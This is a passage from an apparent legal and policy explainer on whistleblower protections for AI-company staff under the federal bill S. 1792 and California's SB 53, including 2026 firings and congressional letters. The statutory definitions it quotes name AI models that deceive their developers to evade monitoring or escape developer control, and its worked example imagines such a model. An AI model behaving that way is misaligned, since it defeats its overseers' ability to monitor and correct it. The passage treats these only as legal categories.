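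A worker who wins their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. Doubling lost pay may matter less to AI researchers than to most workers, because so much of their wealth is in equity. To recover lost shares, they would probably need to use the provision for compensation or the one for other remedies.

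#### The ban on waivers

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not make someone go through arbitration before using them. OpenAI's General Release had a clause in which departing staff gave up whistleblower claims. A clause like that would be unenforceable, at least for claims under the new Act.

The bill would not abolish non-disparagement clauses, though. A company could still pay a departing employee not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement let them make the reports that the Act protects. The bill would therefore not have ended the practice that caused the controversy in May 2024. It would have barred OpenAI from punishing Kokotajlo for taking concerns to Congress, but it gives employees no general right to keep their equity if they refuse to promise public silence.

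### Supporters, critics and the bill's progress

Senator Coons's office listed the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and several AI policy groups among the bill's early supporters in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Kohn, who represented the OpenAI whistleblowers, chairs the National Whistleblower Center's board. Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy later in 2025 to support the bill, according to Senator Grassley's office. Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chaired the Senate committee responsible for it. The groups argued that insiders had often been the first to expose conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

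Luskin supports the bill but wants it to cover companies that break their own safety rules. She thinks the change would have protected staff who complained about the testing of GPT-4o. Violations would also be easier to prove, since an employee could point to a written rule instead of arguing about how much danger was "substantial". But a company could reduce its legal exposure by writing vaguer rules.

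Luskin also notes that the bill offers no financial awards. Congress has usually added them only after setting standards for an industry, and it has not set standards for AI. Under the bill, an OpenAI employee could recover losses from retaliation but would receive nothing for a valuable report that led to no retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the federal proposals, but they too think it fails to address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet.

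Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee when he introduced S. 1792, but the Senate sent the bill to Cassidy's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Submitting an amendment does not add it to the bill, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower provisions.

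Neither S. 1792 nor H.R. 3460 had become law by early December 2026. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it enacts them first, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

### How Congress reacted to Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention on Capitol Hill than S. 1792 had. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, planned a bill to pause advanced AI. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a select committee.

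These proposals addressed the danger Coxon had described, but none would have protected anyone else who warned about it. The obvious political reason was that Anthropic had not punished him. Some lawmakers also doubted his warning, including a senior Democrat who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong."

Republican leaders did not want to move quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI safety before its six-week election recess. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). New York City's council acted sooner, and its speaker invited Coxon to testify on 5 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*).

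### The OpenAI firings and Casar's letter

By then OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The reported evidence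 against the three included disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a private AI safety organisation.

The lawmakers also raised a case closer to ordinary whistleblowing. They wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Casar about security incidents.

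S. 1792 would have treated the people in these episodes very differently:

| Disclosure | Would S. 1792 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees warn executives about poor monitoring | Probably, as an internal report of a specific danger |
| Whistleblowers give Grassley their letter to the SEC | Yes, if they reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken federal law in developing AI |
| Coxon posts his warning on X | No |
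| Coxon testifies to New York City's council | Probably not, because the council is neither part of Congress nor a regulatory agency |
| The three researchers talk to Greenblatt | No, because Redwood is a private organisation |

OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, but no answer appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to Representative Casar's earlier letter of 10 August, but his office complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been transparent enough.

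As a member of the minority, Casar could ask questions but not issue a subpoena. This may soon change, since Democrats made large gains in the November elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, told AI companies to expect inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell lawmakers. The advice is sensible, but it could make companies more reluctant to put new promises to whistleblowers in writing.

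### Would a federal law override California's?

Some broader AI proposals in Congress would limit state law, which could weaken the employee protections in California's SB 53. S. 1792 contains no preemption clause, so employees in California could use their rights under both that bill and SB 53.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A draft has no formal status in Congress, but the two later promoted an introduced bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. In late August, another House member was still pressing for a committee session to amend the bill, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

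The Great American AI Act, which Sayidali and colleagues described in August as a bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. They thought its protections shared the strengths of Grassley's bill only "to an extent".

Preemption could displace SB 53's employee protections, depending on how Congress defines the state laws it overrides. California put those protections in its labour code, but they apply only to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. A clause covering every state law about AI development could therefore suspend them, while one with an exception for employment or whistleblower law would leave them in force. If Congress overrode them without enacting something like S. 1792, AI staff in California would have less protection than now.

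## Whom does California's SB 53 protect, and for saying what to whom?

While the federal bill sat in committee, California enacted its own protections. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, written by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect some of those companies' employees when they report dangers or breaches of these transparency rules.

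SB 53's new sections cover a much smaller group than employees in general, although an older California law, section 1102.5, makes up part of the difference. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) refers only to "employees" when describing what the law prohibits.

### Which companies have to comply

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither type may retaliate against staff who make protected reports, but only large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel.

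The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large frontier developer. Anthropic, which had supported the bill, was not on the list. Other companies may have qualified since, because a single big enough training run makes a company a frontier developer. Companies do not always disclose how much computing power they use, so employees outside the training teams may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

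### Who is a covered employee

The protections are for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property damage.
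2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This list determines who is protected, not what they may report. A covered employee can report a sufficiently serious danger before it harms anyone. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* confused who is protected with what they may report, and so wrongly said that in most cases an employee can safely speak only after someone has been hurt.

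It is unclear how many people the definition covers. The Institute suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. This reading relies on the words "property damage" in the first item, which the transparency rules omit from their version of the list. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

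### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

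- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that is already public. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

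Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees would have to show more than a good-faith concern. That is correct, but they need to show only that they had reasonable grounds to think the danger was real, not prove that it was.

Breaches of the transparency rules are easier to identify. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI skipped a test that its framework required, a covered employee could report this without having to estimate how many people might die. Luskin had wanted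 the federal bill to cover companies that break their own safety rules, which SB 53 already does for large developers.

The employee may take either type of report to:

- the Attorney General
- "a federal authority"
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The list does not include journalists, private organisations or the public. The law does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin is unsure whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this matters little because the federal Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

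Employees can use the California Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. State officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of an early draft of the bill.

### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Like the federal bill, the law does not otherwise restrict non-disparagement clauses.

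The law may also fail to cover some exit agreements. It defines a covered employee as "an employee" and, unlike the federal bill, does not mention former employees. If someone signed a contract like OpenAI's 2024 release after their last day, the company could argue that the ban did not apply because they were no longer a covered employee.

Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in the workplace and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or they can write to each covered employee every year and get an acknowledgement. Anyone who received the yearly letter would also have good evidence that the company considered them covered.

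A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those the report accuses.

An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. The Institute points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished them. The law does not stop a company from trying to identify the person. It also does not define "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the channel.

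### What happens after retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. As in the federal bill, once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The employee can also ask for a temporary court order before the case is decided, such as one blocking a dismissal. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking out. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. An order blocking a dismissal could be valuable to AI staff, who might otherwise miss several instalments of equity while the case went on.

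The financial remedies are less clear. The court may award legal fees, but section 1107.1 does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects disputes over what employees can recover. The section preserves remedies under other state laws, and the Institute thinks a successful employee would be entitled to damages. Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 does not ban employers from requiring arbitration.

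Government penalties are small. A company that breaks California's general whistleblower law faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, and SB 53 did not raise that limit. The maximum fine is 0.002% of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the transparency rules, but this penalty does not cover retaliation.

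### How section 1102.5 protects everyone else

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry and role. Under the current text (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*), an employee may report a violation of the law to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with power to investigate or correct it. They may also testify to a public body holding an inquiry. Again, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the law was broken.

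SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for staff who are not covered employees, including the right to report breaches of SB 53 itself. A software engineer who learns that a frontier developer has concealed a critical safety incident can therefore report it to the Attorney General. The Institute considers this the law's main success because the new legal duties for AI companies gave all their employees more to report.

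Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors or anyone who reports a danger that breaks no law. According to Legalfina's *Section § 1101*, it also does not cover disclosing trade secrets. This could matter at an AI company, where the evidence of a danger may be confidential test results. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception, so it may protect covered employees better, even when they report a breach that both sections cover.

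Luskin notes that employees who don't meet SB 53's definitions can still sue in California courts over dismissals that violate public policy.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety evaluator and a pretraining researcher at a large frontier developer see the same test results for a model. Both reasonably conclude that it could escape the company's control and carry out cyberattacks on its own, causing more than $1 billion in damage. The company has broken no law. Each then tells four audiences about the danger.

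| Who they tell | Does the law protect the evaluator? | Does it protect the researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Their manager | Yes | Probably not |
| The Attorney General | Yes | Probably not |
| A private outside evaluator, such as METR | No | No |
| The public, on X | No | No |

SB 53 protects the evaluator because assessing such risks is their job, the danger meets the statutory definition, and the law covers reports to both the manager and the Attorney General. The company might dispute whether the danger was "specific and substantial", but a named model and test results would make that difficult.

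The researcher has the same information and the same fear, but their job is to build the model. They could argue that they also "managed" risk, perhaps because they removed material about weapons from the training data. If a court agreed, the researcher would have the same protection as the evaluator. If not, section 1102.5 would not help, because the company has broken no law.

If the company had promised in its published framework to fix this kind of problem before using a model, but used the model without fixing it, both employees could report the breach to their manager or the Attorney General. SB 53 would protect the evaluator, and section 1102.5 would protect the researcher.

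Neither law would protect them for telling METR or posting on X, even about a clear breach. Telling a federal agency that tests AI models would be safer, because the agency would probably count as a "federal authority".

### How the protections narrowed

Wiener's previous AI bill, SB 1047, also had whistleblower protections, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who suggested in June 2025 that lawmakers consider protecting more than reports of lawbreaking.

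SB 53's protections narrowed before it became law. The table compares the signed law with the California Legislature's draft *Senate Bill No. 53* of 27 February 2025 and the July version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | February 2025 | July 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
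| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | No limit to one event | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks that count | Any | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Banned restrictions | Rules and policies | Also contracts, including those with outside evaluators | Rules, policies and contracts that restrict covered employees |

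Some changes strengthened the bill: the threshold for deaths and injuries fell by half, and the ban on restrictions was extended to contracts. But the amendment limiting protection to staff in safety roles came very late, between 2 and 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 11 September, warned that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had lost protection. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the organisations and people involved.

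### Criticisms and the case for a narrow law

Several groups that supported early drafts were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Excluding contractors matters particularly in AI because companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The Institute thinks some contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees.

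Critics also consider the danger threshold too high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk might cause. She overstates the burden, since the law requires only reasonable cause, but few people would want to risk their career on an estimate of future casualties. The Institute notes that an employee who expected 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A model that helped a human carry out an enormous cyberattack would not meet the definition either.

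An employee who meets these conditions may still find that nobody can act on the report. The Institute points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over such risks.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might abuse the protection, and that companies were worried about their trade secrets. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed any special rule for AI. They argued that employers can clearly tell which reports existing law protects because it covers illegal acts, while researchers can reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. The Institute also sees an advantage in the narrow definition, because safety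 staff are likely to make better-informed reports.

The trade secrets argument is fairly weak. Even the broad February draft protected only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company, and the final law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The business groups had a better point about clarity, since it is hard to say when a danger becomes "specific and substantial". But restricting the protections to covered employees did not solve this problem, and it meant companies and employees could also dispute who counts as "covered".

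### The law in 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services has opened a portal where frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, as described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The portal is not a whistleblower channel, but section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a breach of the law to the office, because the office is a government agency.

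Company rules have also begun to reflect the law. OpenAI's January 2026 policy mentions SB 53, and Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board match the schedule the law sets for large developers.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on covered employees' disclosures. It will contain only anonymised, combined information and leave out anything that could expose an employee's identity or a company's trade secrets. It need not count disclosures that other staff make under section 1102.5, so it may understate how often AI employees report concerns to the state.
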